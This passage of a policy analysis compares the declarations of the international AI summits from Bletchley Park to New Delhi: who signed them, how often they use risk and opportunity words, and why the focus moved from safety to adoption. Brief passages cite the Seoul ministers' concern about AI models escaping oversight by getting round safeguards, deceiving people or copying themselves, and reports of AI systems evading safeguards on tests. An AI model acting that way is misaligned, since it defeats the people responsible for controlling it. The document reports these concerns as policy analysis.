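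The ministers' statement is harder to explain, because it was for a much wider group that included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its subject may have been part of the difficulty, since it gives AI safety institutes a "unique role" and China was not in the international network those institutes later formed. Velasco and colleagues later warned that relying heavily on this network could make China feel excluded and discourage it from taking part in the summits.

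The positions were reversed in Paris, where China endorsed the statement and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British government spokesperson told the Guardian that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The government said it still agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris that day. The prime minister's spokesperson said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

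Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal. The closest thing to an explanation is JD Vance's speech warning the summit against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). If that was its reason, the two governments refused the text on nearly opposite grounds, because the United States feared that governments would regulate too much, while the other government thought the text asked too little of them on security.

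It would be a mistake to take the British explanation entirely at face value, however.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the phrases "national security" or "global governance", and Britain endorsed it a year later. Britain may simply have preferred not to differ from the United States, which made the same two choices, but that is a guess based on the pattern of endorsements.

The United States had interests at the New Delhi summit beyond the wording of a voluntary declaration. According to Fortune, the American government said that no country can build all of its AI technology alone, that countries can still keep their strategic autonomy, and that "America wants to help". During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure supplies of computer chips that is meant to counter Chinese AI efforts.

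China reportedly had only a small presence in New Delhi, probably partly because the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that India was also presenting itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China, which gave China little reason to raise the summit's profile. Yet China endorsed the declaration, so the size of a government's delegation is a poor guide to whether it will sign.

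### Companies, scientists, campaigners and the public

Companies have had better access than any other participants from outside government. They had seats in the leaders' sessions at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and their own roundtable in New Delhi. They do not negotiate the declarations, but they can talk directly to the people who approve them.

Scientists have a narrower but recognised role. They supply evidence and proposals, and governments decide what to do with them. The ministers in Seoul said they looked forward to the final version of the report by Yoshua Bengio's group, due before the Paris summit. Researchers also sat on working groups for the Paris and New Delhi summits.

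Civil society groups, meaning charities, campaigners and other non-profit organisations, have gained more access to the summits over time, but not much influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) traces their access through the series. Few took part at Bletchley Park. France gave them places on a steering committee and in working groups, which had mixed results, but restricted access to the main summit. India set up expert groups, put civil society sessions on the official programme and let in the general public.

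On the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present, the organisers did not allow civil society to attend. Hickok and colleagues describe a wider "participation paradox", in which campaigners are increasingly invited to speak on panels but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok's team work for organisations that ran a large side event in New Delhi, so they have an interest in better access, but they also have first-hand knowledge of the arrangements.

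That side event drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Its organisers also paid for four dozen experts from Global Majority countries to travel to the summit, according to the Global Network Initiative (2026), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. These experts were few compared with the 600,000 visitors, but they were able to follow a negotiation and could have commented on a draft if they had been shown one.

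*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) reports that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the 793 public events at the New Delhi summit, while multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. That left roughly 200 events for everyone else. Leaders and chief executives had high-level sessions, but there was no "Civil Society Plenary" with similar access to heads of state.

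Gupta directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and is a strong critic of the Modi government. The article appeared the day before the summit opened, so it describes the programme, not what happened at the sessions. The shares are still useful because they concern who organised the events, which is easier to establish than who influenced whom. They are less useful for judging independent researchers because the analysis groups some academic institutions with the government.

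Some of the obstacles were practical. Hotel rooms in New Delhi reached 6,000 dollars a night, according to Gupta. Alanoca and Okolo repeat a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She made it on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room as the last session of the last day.

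The groups that felt left out have disagreed about what to do. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, many who had been enthusiastic about Bletchley Park were extremely disappointed with the final text in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign it. Before New Delhi, the AI Now Institute questioned in *Reframing Impact* (2026) whether groups that want to hold technology companies to account should attend at all. It complained of opaque organisation and "box-checking" consultation, and thought campaigns within countries might be a better use of time.

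Others have organised their own meetings alongside the official ones. Alanoca and Okolo describe how events on AI safety, participatory AI research and research from the Global South have become more formal as the main programme has narrowed. These events give critics a place to meet, but they also make it easier for a host to point to lively side events while keeping the leaders' sessions closed.

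### The Global Majority

India was the first Global Majority country to host a summit in the series, though that may not have changed who has influence. The fullest recent study of Global Majority participation in AI governance, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), reviewed national and regional AI strategies, draft laws, a treaty, international principles and high-level meetings to see which countries had taken part in each.

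They found a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership in the summits hosted by the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They trace this to inequalities that long predate the summits. Governments with few AI specialists, little computing power and small travel budgets struggle to prepare a position, let alone persuade others to adopt it. In low-income countries, only 27% of people use the internet.

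Okolo and Raji's main conclusion about participation is that Global Majority countries should help originate agreements, not just attend from the sidelines or sign what others have drafted. To make that possible, they recommend training officials, paying for travel and local research, rotating leadership positions and measuring inclusion with clear indicators.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty, shows why drafting and signing should be measured separately. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but as of July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed. At the AI summits, governments have more often done the reverse, signing texts they had little part in writing.

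Okolo and Raji's study is limited evidence about the summits. They reviewed documents but did not count delegates, interview negotiators or compare drafts. Most of their information runs to mid-2025, so they discuss New Delhi only as a future event. Okolo also co-wrote the critical article on New Delhi with Alanoca, so the two works are not fully independent.

At the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed an African declaration on AI. Ten months later, 12 African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A lack of interest in AI can't explain the low number in New Delhi, because African governments were willing to sign a text on AI when the meeting was in Africa and the text was about African priorities.

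### Who could change the text?

People who praise a summit for its size usually mean that a larger meeting is more legitimate. Velasco and colleagues define legitimacy as broad recognition that a forum is fair, is representative and has authority, and they distinguish between attending a summit and being able to shape its agreements. Inviting more participants makes a summit look more representative, but it makes the summit fairer only if some of the additional participants can influence its agreements.

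The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments were asked on 5 February whether the European Commission should endorse the Paris statement on behalf of the Union. They had all agreed by the evening of the next day. Italy thought there were too few details about the planned public-interest AI platform, but it did not get the passage rewritten. It voted in favour and attached a note reserving the right to decide later whether to join.

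At that stage, even a G7 member was being asked only to accept or reject the text, but the wording could still change. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February said that participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the final version, they merely take note of discussions in other international forums. Someone replaced the sentence in the last four days, after the EU governments had voted, but the documents do not show who.

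Most of the influence probably came earlier. Australia sat on the steering committee and in the working groups that led the Paris outcomes, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). Some Global Majority governments also did more than attend. Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were five of the nine founding members of the public-interest platform.

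Officials had nearly settled the wording of the New Delhi declaration before the leaders met, so the leaders' speeches and the 600,000 visitors can have had little effect on it. The four countries that joined after the summit did not change it. Governments that took part in the seven working groups had a better chance of influencing it, because the declaration refers to the voluntary guidelines and platforms those groups prepared. India had the most influence. The best argument that New Delhi was more inclusive is that a Global Majority government chose the subjects and led the drafting.

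Governments can also exert influence by threatening not to sign, though this works much better for some than for others. When the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, it made headlines the same day, but a reader would have to compare two long lists to notice that Nigeria and South Africa are missing from New Delhi's. A host that wants the United States to sign has good reason to avoid wording the American government dislikes. A long list of endorsers may therefore mean that the text asks for little, rather than that many governments helped to write it.

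Velasco and colleagues propose solving the problem by splitting the summits in two. A core group would negotiate on the most advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. Their provisional core consists of fifteen countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no African or Latin American country, not even Kenya, which belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. They argue that a small group is more likely to reach agreements it can act on, and that countries with fewer resources already have a voice in other global institutions.

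That may well be true of agreements on testing, which need the cooperation of the few countries where companies build the most capable models. It is a weaker argument for leaving other countries out of decisions about acceptable risk, since a dangerous model could harm people far from its developer. Okolo and Raji's proposals for training and funding would not remove this conflict, but they would help more governments contribute before a text is finished.

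The Geneva summit will test whether wider participation survives a move back to Europe. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer researchers and campaigners from the Global Majority will come, and Alanoca and Okolo point to visas and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities. They want the organisers to support participants who need it and to involve civil society in designing the agenda. The declaration is still unwritten in early December 2026, so helping people take part in the preparations would be worth more than helping them attend the summit in June.

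## How do the declarations balance opportunity and risk?

In all five declarations from the four summits, governments praised what AI could do and wrote that it should be trustworthy. In 2023 and 2024 they also described particular dangers and set out some work on them, but by 2026 they named no dangers and devoted most of the text to spreading AI. The change was uneven, since the most detailed passage on severe risks comes from Seoul in 2024 rather than Bletchley Park in 2023. The New Delhi declaration also commits governments to very little, even on access to AI.

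### Counting the words

One quick way to compare the texts is to count words typical of risk and opportunity framing. The table below counts every word built on seven stems: "risk", "safe" and "secur" for danger and protection; "benefit" and "opportunit" for what AI might bring; and "access" and "adopt" for spreading it. The count for "secur", for example, includes "secure", "security" and "cybersecurity".

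The count uses the versions published by the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, the Élysée and India's Ministry of External Affairs. It covers the body of each text but not titles, section headings, footnotes or the closing lists of countries. It also omits the annex to the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement on safety research. "Safeguard" does not count as a "safe" word because it can refer to protecting anything, and the ministers in Seoul used it for intellectual property. Names and set phrases count, whatever they refer to.

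The table shows word counts per 1,000 words of text, with raw counts in brackets, because the texts differ in length. The Seoul ministers' text, for example, is more than twice as long as the leaders'. The Bletchley Declaration has 18 "risk" words in a body of 1,135 words, or 15.9 per 1,000.

| Stem | Bletchley Park, 2023 (1,135 words) | Seoul leaders, 2024 (682 words) | Seoul ministers, 2024 (1,771 words) | Paris, 2025 (793 words) | New Delhi, 2026 (891 words) |
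|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 12.4 (22) | 1.3 (1) | 0 (0) |
| safe | 13.2 (15) | 17.6 (12) | 14.1 (25) | 7.6 (6) | 0 (0) |
| secur | 1.8 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 6.2 (11) | 2.5 (2) | 3.4 (3) |
| benefit | 1.8 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 4.5 (8) | 1.3 (1) | 4.5 (4) |
| opportunit | 2.6 (3) | 2.9 (2) | 0 (0) | 1.3 (1) | 1.1 (1) |
| access | 0.9 (1) | 0 (0) | 1.7 (3) | 1.3 (1) | 7.9 (7) |
| adopt | 0 (0) | 1.5 (1) | 0.6 (1) | 1.3 (1) | 7.9 (7) |

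The Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations differ most clearly. "Risk" and "safe" together account for 33 words in the Bletchley Declaration, or 29.1 per 1,000, and none in the New Delhi text. "Access" and "adopt" together rise from 0.9 per 1,000 words in the Bletchley Declaration to 15.7 in the New Delhi text, almost exactly the rate of "risk" alone at Bletchley.

Governments mentioned AI's benefits about as often in 2023 as in 2026, though. Words beginning with "benefit" or "opportunit" appear five times in total in each declaration. But in New Delhi, governments wrote about how to spread AI where they had earlier written about what could go wrong. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly judges that diffusion, adoption and development replaced "AI safety" as the organising idea.

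Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), made a similar comparison after the New Delhi summit and observed that its declaration never uses "risk" or "safety". This is correct, and the text contains no other form of "safe", even in its headings.

Bologa describes the passage on security less exactly. According to Bologa, the declaration states that "potential security aspects remain important", but the governments wrote that deepening their understanding of those aspects remains important. Bologa also describes the proposed response as voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance, omitting the "appropriate policy frameworks" that the governments listed, a phrase broad enough to include legislation.

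### What the count misses

Some of the words counted in the table have little to do with AI policy. The two "secur" words in the Bletchley Declaration are "food security" and "cybersecurity". The "adopt" word in the Seoul leaders' text refers to the UN General Assembly adopting a resolution, and the one in the Paris statement refers to it adopting the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Without these, the only mention of AI adoption in the texts from before 2026 is in the Seoul ministers' text. New Delhi's count would fall from seven to six, because one use is about adopting "technical solutions" for security. These corrections make the contrast a little sharper.

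The stems are a poor measure of the Paris statement. Five of the seven occur there only once, so one more use of any of them would double its rate. The seven stems also miss the statement's main subjects. The body uses "public interest" and "sustainable" five times each, and the governments also wrote about open models, market concentration, energy use and working conditions. Someone relying on the table might place Paris halfway between Bletchley Park and New Delhi and overlook its distinct concerns.

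The rate for "safe" in the Paris declaration, 7.6 per 1,000 words, is more than half the rate in the Bletchley Park declaration. This is also misleading, because none of the six mentions describes a danger. Two are in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and another is in the name of the first summit.

A count also ignores the order of a text. The first two paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration focus on opportunity, including in health, education, food, clean energy and the climate. Later, the governments recommend considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Maximising benefits is a much stronger aim than taking risks into account, so even the text best known for its warnings leans towards benefits on regulation.

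The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "risk", but the governments may still have had dangers in mind. One of its seven thematic parts deals with "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Specialists usually distinguish security, meaning protection against deliberate attacks such as the theft of a model, from safety, which also covers accidents and systems behaving in unintended ways. Diplomats are often less strict about the distinction, and the governments may have meant "security" to cover both.

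*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, is a generous account of the passage. It describes a cautious tone on safety risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens. AFP supplied those examples. The governments mentioned none of them, so the text doesn't show which of these risks they had agreed were a concern.

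Translation also blurs the distinction between "safe" and "secure". *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*, an article Swissinfo translated from French, quotes the declaration as calling for "safe" AI. The English original uses "secure", and the French word "sûr" can mean either. A Swiss reader could therefore think the governments had used the word "safe", which CEPA correctly reports as missing.

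### Severe harm from frontier AI, text by text

Following one subject through all five texts avoids some of these problems. Severe harm from frontier AI is a good choice because it was the reason for holding the first summit.

At Bletchley Park, the governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This could happen if people deliberately misused a model, or failed to control one whose behaviour did not match what they wanted. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote only that risks "may arise" and that harm was a "potential", and this cautious wording made it easier for governments that doubted the danger to sign.

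The Seoul Declaration recognises that organisations developing and deploying frontier AI have a "particular responsibility", but does not describe what might go wrong.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement, issued the day after the leaders' Seoul Declaration, explains more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration what would make a model dangerous, though it does not use the word "catastrophic". Two of the severe risks it describes are a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group trying to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

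The ministers also listed what to consider when assessing a model, including its capabilities, its safeguards, foreseeable misuse and the wider system it might become part of. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on risk thresholds, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. A testing team could start designing experiments from this passage, but "catastrophic harm" is too vague to measure. The table shows that the ministers' statement still uses "risk" words at a lower rate than the Bletchley Park declaration, because two-thirds of its headings concern other subjects.

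The only risks governments named in the Paris statement were to "information integrity", meaning roughly the public's ability to find reliable information. They did not mention severe harm. They commended the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

Before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft from 30 January 2025 that was almost identical to the final text. It pointed out that the draft had dropped the thresholds and any plan to work on them later. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems.

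Transformer also found that the broader agenda had done little to bring firmer action on harms that AI already causes. On jobs and energy, the main result was a set of observatories to study the problem. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that had taken part in the consultation, nevertheless called the energy observatory an "important step forward".

The New Delhi declaration kept a single clause on risk, worded so much like one from Bletchley Park that the drafters may well have worked from it. In 2023 the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later clause replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits the actions, and weakens "especially urgent" to "important".

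According to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), the New Delhi text also lacks specific commitments on enforceable safety standards, shared research agendas, and known harms such as bias, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs. DFRLab, a research group that studies digital threats, partly excuses these gaps because the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. This defence is fair for standards but weak for research, because governments at Bletchley Park did write down a shared agenda for frontier AI, which included building a common scientific understanding of the risks and developing tools for safety testing.

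Seven months after the New Delhi summit, leaders again warned of severe harm in a joint text, this time outside the summit series. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first praises AI's potential to improve lives, then warns that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if not properly managed. The declaration at Bletchley Park followed the same order, but leaders could now point to recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards on tests and exploiting vulnerabilities.

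The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the EU and 20 countries backed a call for UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, help to verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The idea of a threshold has also returned, although governments could explore the institution and still decide against it.

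### How much did governments promise?

Diplomats choose verbs with care, because the verb shows how far a government is willing to go. Five levels are enough to sort the main clauses of the declarations:

- "Resolve" and "commit" are the strongest, since governments use them for promises about their own conduct.
- "Plan", "intend", "aim" and "will" express an intention, usually with less ceremony.
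- "Support", "welcome" and "encourage" give approval to something or urge others to do it.
- "Recognise", "acknowledge" and "affirm" accept that something is true or important.
- "Note" and "take note" only register that something exists.

This ranking is an unofficial reading aid, but UN practice supports its lowest level. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) reiterates that both terms express neither approval nor disapproval.

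According to a legal opinion reprinted in UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, taking note of a UN report without further comment can authorise an action the report proposes. This applies when the action needs the General Assembly's decision and existing funds can cover it. Otherwise, the phrase only acknowledges that the Assembly has received the report. AI summits have no common budget or secretariat to authorise, so the neutral meaning fits them better. Their drafters could also have used warmer UN phrases, such as "takes note with appreciation", "welcomes" and "endorses".

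The declarations create no legal duty, even where governments "commit" to something. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) classifies the New Delhi declaration as a "non-binding instrument". The choice of verb shows how much political weight governments put behind a sentence.

| Verb | On risk and security | On opportunity and access |
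|---|---|---|
| Resolve, commit | **Bletchley Park:** support a research network on frontier AI safety. **Seoul ministers:** advance further reports on AI risk. | **Seoul ministers:** ease access to AI resources and promote AI education. **New Delhi:** advance "shared aspirations" for AI's benefits. |
| Plan, intend, aim, will | **Seoul ministers:** identify thresholds for severe risk. **Paris:** keep addressing risks to information integrity. | **Seoul ministers:** support the adoption of AI in key industries. |
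| Support, welcome, encourage | **Bletchley Park:** encourage openness about plans to control dangerous capabilities. **Seoul leaders:** support efforts to create AI safety institutes. | **Bletchley Park:** welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. |
| Recognise, affirm | **Bletchley Park:** affirm the special responsibility of frontier developers. **New Delhi:** recognise the importance of security and the development of the Trusted AI Commons. | **New Delhi:** recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources. |
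| Note, take note | **Seoul leaders:** note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. **Paris:** note the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. | **New Delhi:** take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Global AI Impact Commons. |

Of the declarations, the Seoul ministerial statement differs most in its balance when judged by its verbs instead of its word count. The text is largely about safety, but the ministers used "committed" four times, always under innovation or inclusivity. For example, they were committed to easier access to AI resources for small firms and researchers. Under safety they "recognised", "affirmed" and "planned". They did "resolve" to support further scientific reports on risk, but only in the closing part.

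Strong verbs in a declaration can introduce weak commitments, and a target date is more useful for accountability. The governments at Bletchley Park used "resolve" four times, but they resolved only to work together, intensify their cooperation, support research and keep talking. None of this required anyone to make a model safer. The ministers in Seoul only "planned" to identify risk thresholds, but they set a target date, so anyone could later check whether the proposals existed.

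In the New Delhi declaration, eight sentences present initiatives from the summit's working groups, six using "take note" and two using "recognise". Access gets no stronger support than security, although the word count might suggest otherwise. The governments only took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. They used the slightly warmer "recognised" for the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical resources, tests and good practices.

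The many governments that endorsed the declaration did not endorse the charter by doing so. They only noted that it exists. The declaration uses "committed" once, at the very end, where the governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". Aspirations are hopes rather than plans, so this commitment is hard to break.

Critics of the text differed mainly in how much they had expected. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding law on them. The declaration's wording is closer to Kak's description, though in some sentences governments only take note of something, which is weaker than a promise.

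The number of signatories is a plausible reason for the loose wording, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, argues that the wording is loose because a text that 89 parties can accept will be broad and generic. India's government told AFP that it had delayed publication by a day to maximise the number of signatories. In Seoul, however, ten countries and the EU, all close partners, produced a vaguer text on severe risks than the ministers of 27 countries and the EU did a day later.

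The New Delhi draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February does not show whether negotiators toned down the text to attract more signatures. It already contained the final passage on security, so any toning down happened before that date. The cover note describes the draft as "revised", which suggests there was an earlier version.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) makes firm commitments to specific actions. It is separate from the Paris summit's 2025 statement and does not belong to the summit series. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including "loss of control", and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard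 format. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

Even here, the wording is weaker on harder subjects. Policymakers only "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks on who should pay for large-scale damage. The signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting serious incidents.

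### Three ways of joining the two aims

In the declarations, governments connect opportunity and risk in three ways and rarely present them as simple opposites. How they connect the two affects what a government has reason to do about a dangerous model.

The Bletchley Declaration treats safety as a condition of benefiting from AI. Taken literally, this means a government that wants the benefits has to deal with safety first. The declaration's first two sentences say that AI could transform human wellbeing, peace and prosperity, and that "to realise this" people should design, develop and use it safely. The last paragraph repeats the idea, describing safety research as a way to ensure that people can enjoy the benefits responsibly.

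In Seoul, safety and benefit became separate goals. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own part of their statement. Governments can therefore pursue all three, but they can also make progress on one while neglecting another. In their annex, the leaders kept the earlier idea that safety supports innovation, calling safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation".

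The New Delhi declaration presents trust as a means to adoption. The governments call secure and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of it for society and the economy. On this reasoning, people who trust AI will use it, and wide use will bring the benefits described in the rest of the declaration.

The Paris statement combines New Delhi's reasoning with Bletchley Park's by making the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". British and French ministers had explained the link a few weeks earlier in their foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. They wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety" because "safety brings trust".

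Suppose millions of people happily use a model for office work, and the same model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The Bletchley Park view is that the developer should fix this danger before anyone counts on the benefits. If safety and innovation are separate goals, a government can weigh the danger against the benefits. If the purpose of safety is trust, there is little reason to act until users find out about the danger, because they already trust the model.

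Patients may also distrust a medical AI system that works well, and good publicity would then raise adoption without making the system any safer. Trust is a useful measure of safety only when people have reliable information about the system.

Still, the argument from trust is practical because it gives economy ministries, and countries without frontier developers, a reason to care about safety that fits what they already want. It also doesn't have to produce a weak text. The signatories of the November 2026 declaration also wanted "safe adoption", and they argued that independent evaluation would create the trust needed for wider use of AI. Governments in New Delhi had been content to build that trust with shared tools and voluntary guidance, but nine months later this much smaller group thought it required outside evaluators and a way to switch the models off.

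## Why did the emphasis move from managing risk to spreading AI?

The emphasis began to move while Joe Biden was still US president, so Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 cannot have started it. The change of host best explains the timing. Four other explanations account for part of what followed: American pressure, demand from countries with little AI of their own, impatience with the Bletchley Park summit's focus on extreme harms, and commercial interests. All five could be true at once.

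### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park concentrate on severe risks from frontier AI |
| Spring 2024 | French officials plan an "AI Action Summit" with safety as one of five topics |
| 21–22 May 2024 | The Seoul summit adds innovation and inclusivity to safety |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US presidential election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
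| 30 January 2025 | Date on the leaked draft of the Paris statement |
| 11 February 2025 | JD Vance speaks in Paris |
| February 2026 | Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, speaks in New Delhi |

Rishi Sunak's government organised the first summit, at Bletchley Park, around severe risks. Less than seven months later, it co-hosted the Seoul summit and so accepted a broader agenda, although neither Britain nor the United States had changed government.

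France had chosen the summit's new title by 19 July 2024, more than three months before the American election. That day, the presenter of the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) introduced Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, as the leader of "what they're calling an AI Action Summit". CSIS also reported the new title at the time. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes Bouverot's explanation on the podcast that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which in her view held people back.

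The summits' initial focus on catastrophic risk was also unusual for British AI policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that policy back to the 2010s and finds that for most of that time ministers and parliamentary committees worried about bias, privacy and jobs. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the real risks of AI "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines, and proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The national strategy of 2021 aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower" and left catastrophic risks to a section near the end.

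ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a year later Britain held a summit about catastrophic risks. The later move towards opportunity was therefore partly a return to what governments had wanted from AI before ChatGPT alarmed them. The British government made a similar return at home. When it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the technology minister, Peter Kyle, wrote that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety".

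### What the hosts wanted

France's interest in AI as an industry predates its summit. On 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' session in Seoul, Macron gathered AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée Palace. He reaffirmed that AI was a strategic priority, with nearly €2.5 billion from a public investment plan, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2024).

Anne Bouverot worked on both France's national plans and the summit. She had co-chaired the commission behind the 2024 report *AI: our ambition for France*, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. The summit's organisers hoped it would boost investment in Europe's AI sector, as the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported. Macron urged AI firms at the summit to choose France over Britain, the United States or China, according to Landi (2025),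 in *‘Long live AI’*. He presented France's nuclear power stations as an advantage over American fossil fuels, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

A wish for investment does not by itself explain why France pushed severe risks so far aside, since a host can court investors and also discuss dangerous models. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that researchers and companies had to present their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the article for the British defence think tank, studies extreme risks and was plainly disappointed, but other participants could easily have contradicted his account of the venues and programme.

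French officials may not have believed that AI posed catastrophic risks. According to Transformer, Bouverot dismissed such risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Her scepticism and France's commercial interest led to the same programme, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

There is more evidence about what India gained from its summit than about why it chose its agenda. Fortune judged that India had largely succeeded in presenting itself as a major player in the investment boom, and reported that some participants found the summit more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Neither observation shows what Indian officials intended when they started planning. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier, so it was already involved in a broader agenda.

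Britain also had a national interest in focusing on risk. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. But a medium-sized country with good researchers could lead on safety. Later hosts had other strengths to advertise and chose other subjects.

The hosts' interests explain the timing well, because the programme changed each time the host did. But almost any agenda will serve some interest of the country that wrote it, so the explanation is fairly hard to disprove. The French case is convincing because the evidence dates from before the summit. For India, comparable evidence would be internal planning papers like the Swiss ones.

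### What the Americans said

JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the new emphasis in Paris on 11 February 2025. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the audience that his subject was opportunity rather than safety, which had given the first summit its title. He made four points:

- American AI should remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States should be the partner of choice for other countries.
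- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and create jobs in the United States.

Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance complained about the EU's rules on online content and personal data, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that large established companies are often the keenest on safety rules, and that politicians should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the companies.

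The speech was less hostile to regulation than its most quoted lines suggest. Vance asked for international regulation that "fosters the creation of AI technology, rather than strangles it", and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which he described as dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. Safety concerns would not all "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters". He focused on misuse by authoritarian governments and barely discussed the possibility that a model could be dangerous in American hands.

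A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, went further. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he welcomed the change in summit titles from safety to action to impact as "clearly a positive development", but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He said that too many international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI governance, still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

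Kratsios told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules should be local to suit particular people, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left unused for decades out of fear. At home, though, he saw a lack of public trust as one of two main limits on adoption, and said that earning it would take policies to safeguard the public interest. The other was uncertainty about regulation, for which he recommended updating existing rules sector by sector.

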